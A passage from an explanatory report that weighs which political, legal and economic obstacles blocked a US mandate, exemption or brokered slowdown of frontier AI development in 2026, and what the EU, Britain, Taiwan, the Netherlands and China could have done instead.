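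### Which obstacles would have been enough

An explanation can be judged by asking which forms of government backing its obstacle would have stopped on its own. Some obstacles would have stopped every form, and some only one.

| Obstacle on its own | Could it have stopped a mandate? | An exemption? | A brokered slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition from the administration | Yes, unless Congress overrode a veto | Yes, unless Congress overrode a veto | Yes |
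| No defined terms | Yes | No, because developers could settle them later | Yes |
| Late requests | Probably, for 2026 | Possibly, for 2026 | No |
| The race with China | Only a long one | Possibly, if officials thought a pause would help China | Only a long one |
| Distrust of the companies | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Disagreement over a waiver | No | No | No |
| Antitrust risk | No | No | Possibly, because official encouragement gives no immunity |
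| Cost to investors | No | No, but developers might not use it | Yes, if a leading developer refused to join |

The administration's opposition was the most powerful obstacle because it affected every option, but it was not absolute. In December 2020, Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet platforms from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him. An exemption in a popular defense bill could therefore have survived a president's objection. But members would have had to want the exemption enough to keep it in the bill, and in 2026 they could not agree on the rest of the bill either.

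The lack of defined terms would have been enough to stop a mandate or a brokered slowdown. Even if Trump had agreed to help on 12 September, the companies would still have had to decide what to slow, by how much and for how long. Judging by how slowly the September accord got started, that would have taken some time. With the president's full support, they might have agreed on a short, fixed waiting period by December. A year-long slowdown with reliable checks would have been much harder.

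These two obstacles also reinforced each other. Officials who doubted the danger had no reason to spend time on the details, and without details the companies could not show them a modest version with little downside. Removing the legal risk or settling the argument over a waiver would probably have led to more talks between developers, but a slowdown would still have needed a willing president or enough votes in Congress to act without the president's support.

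### What other governments could have done

Governments outside the United States had some ways to slow AI development in 2026, but all of them were weaker than an American order or agreement. The EU had the most developed powers, because its AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to reduce a serious risk from one of the most capable models, or restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. An American company would be hurt by losing European customers but could keep training its next model in the United States. The Commission could also have given developers informal guidance on how to arrange a joint safety halt, but generous guidance was unlikely because its top antitrust official thought competition made AI safer.

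Britain's Parliament could have required Google DeepMind to pause certain research in London, but Google could have moved the work to California, and the requirement would not have applied to Anthropic or OpenAI.

Taiwan and the Netherlands could have affected every leading developer at once. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced ones. Either government could have restricted exports to slow the growth of computing power. But developers would have kept the chips they already had, so the effect would have taken months to build up. Restrictions would also have damaged each country's most valuable company and provoked the United States, on which both countries rely for military support.

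China could have ordered its own developers to slow down and offered to keep the order in place if American developers slowed down too. That would have answered the argument that American restraint would only help China. But Chinese developers were behind, so slowing them down would not have delayed frontier AI development unless American developers also slowed down, and the US government had given China little reason to expect that they would.
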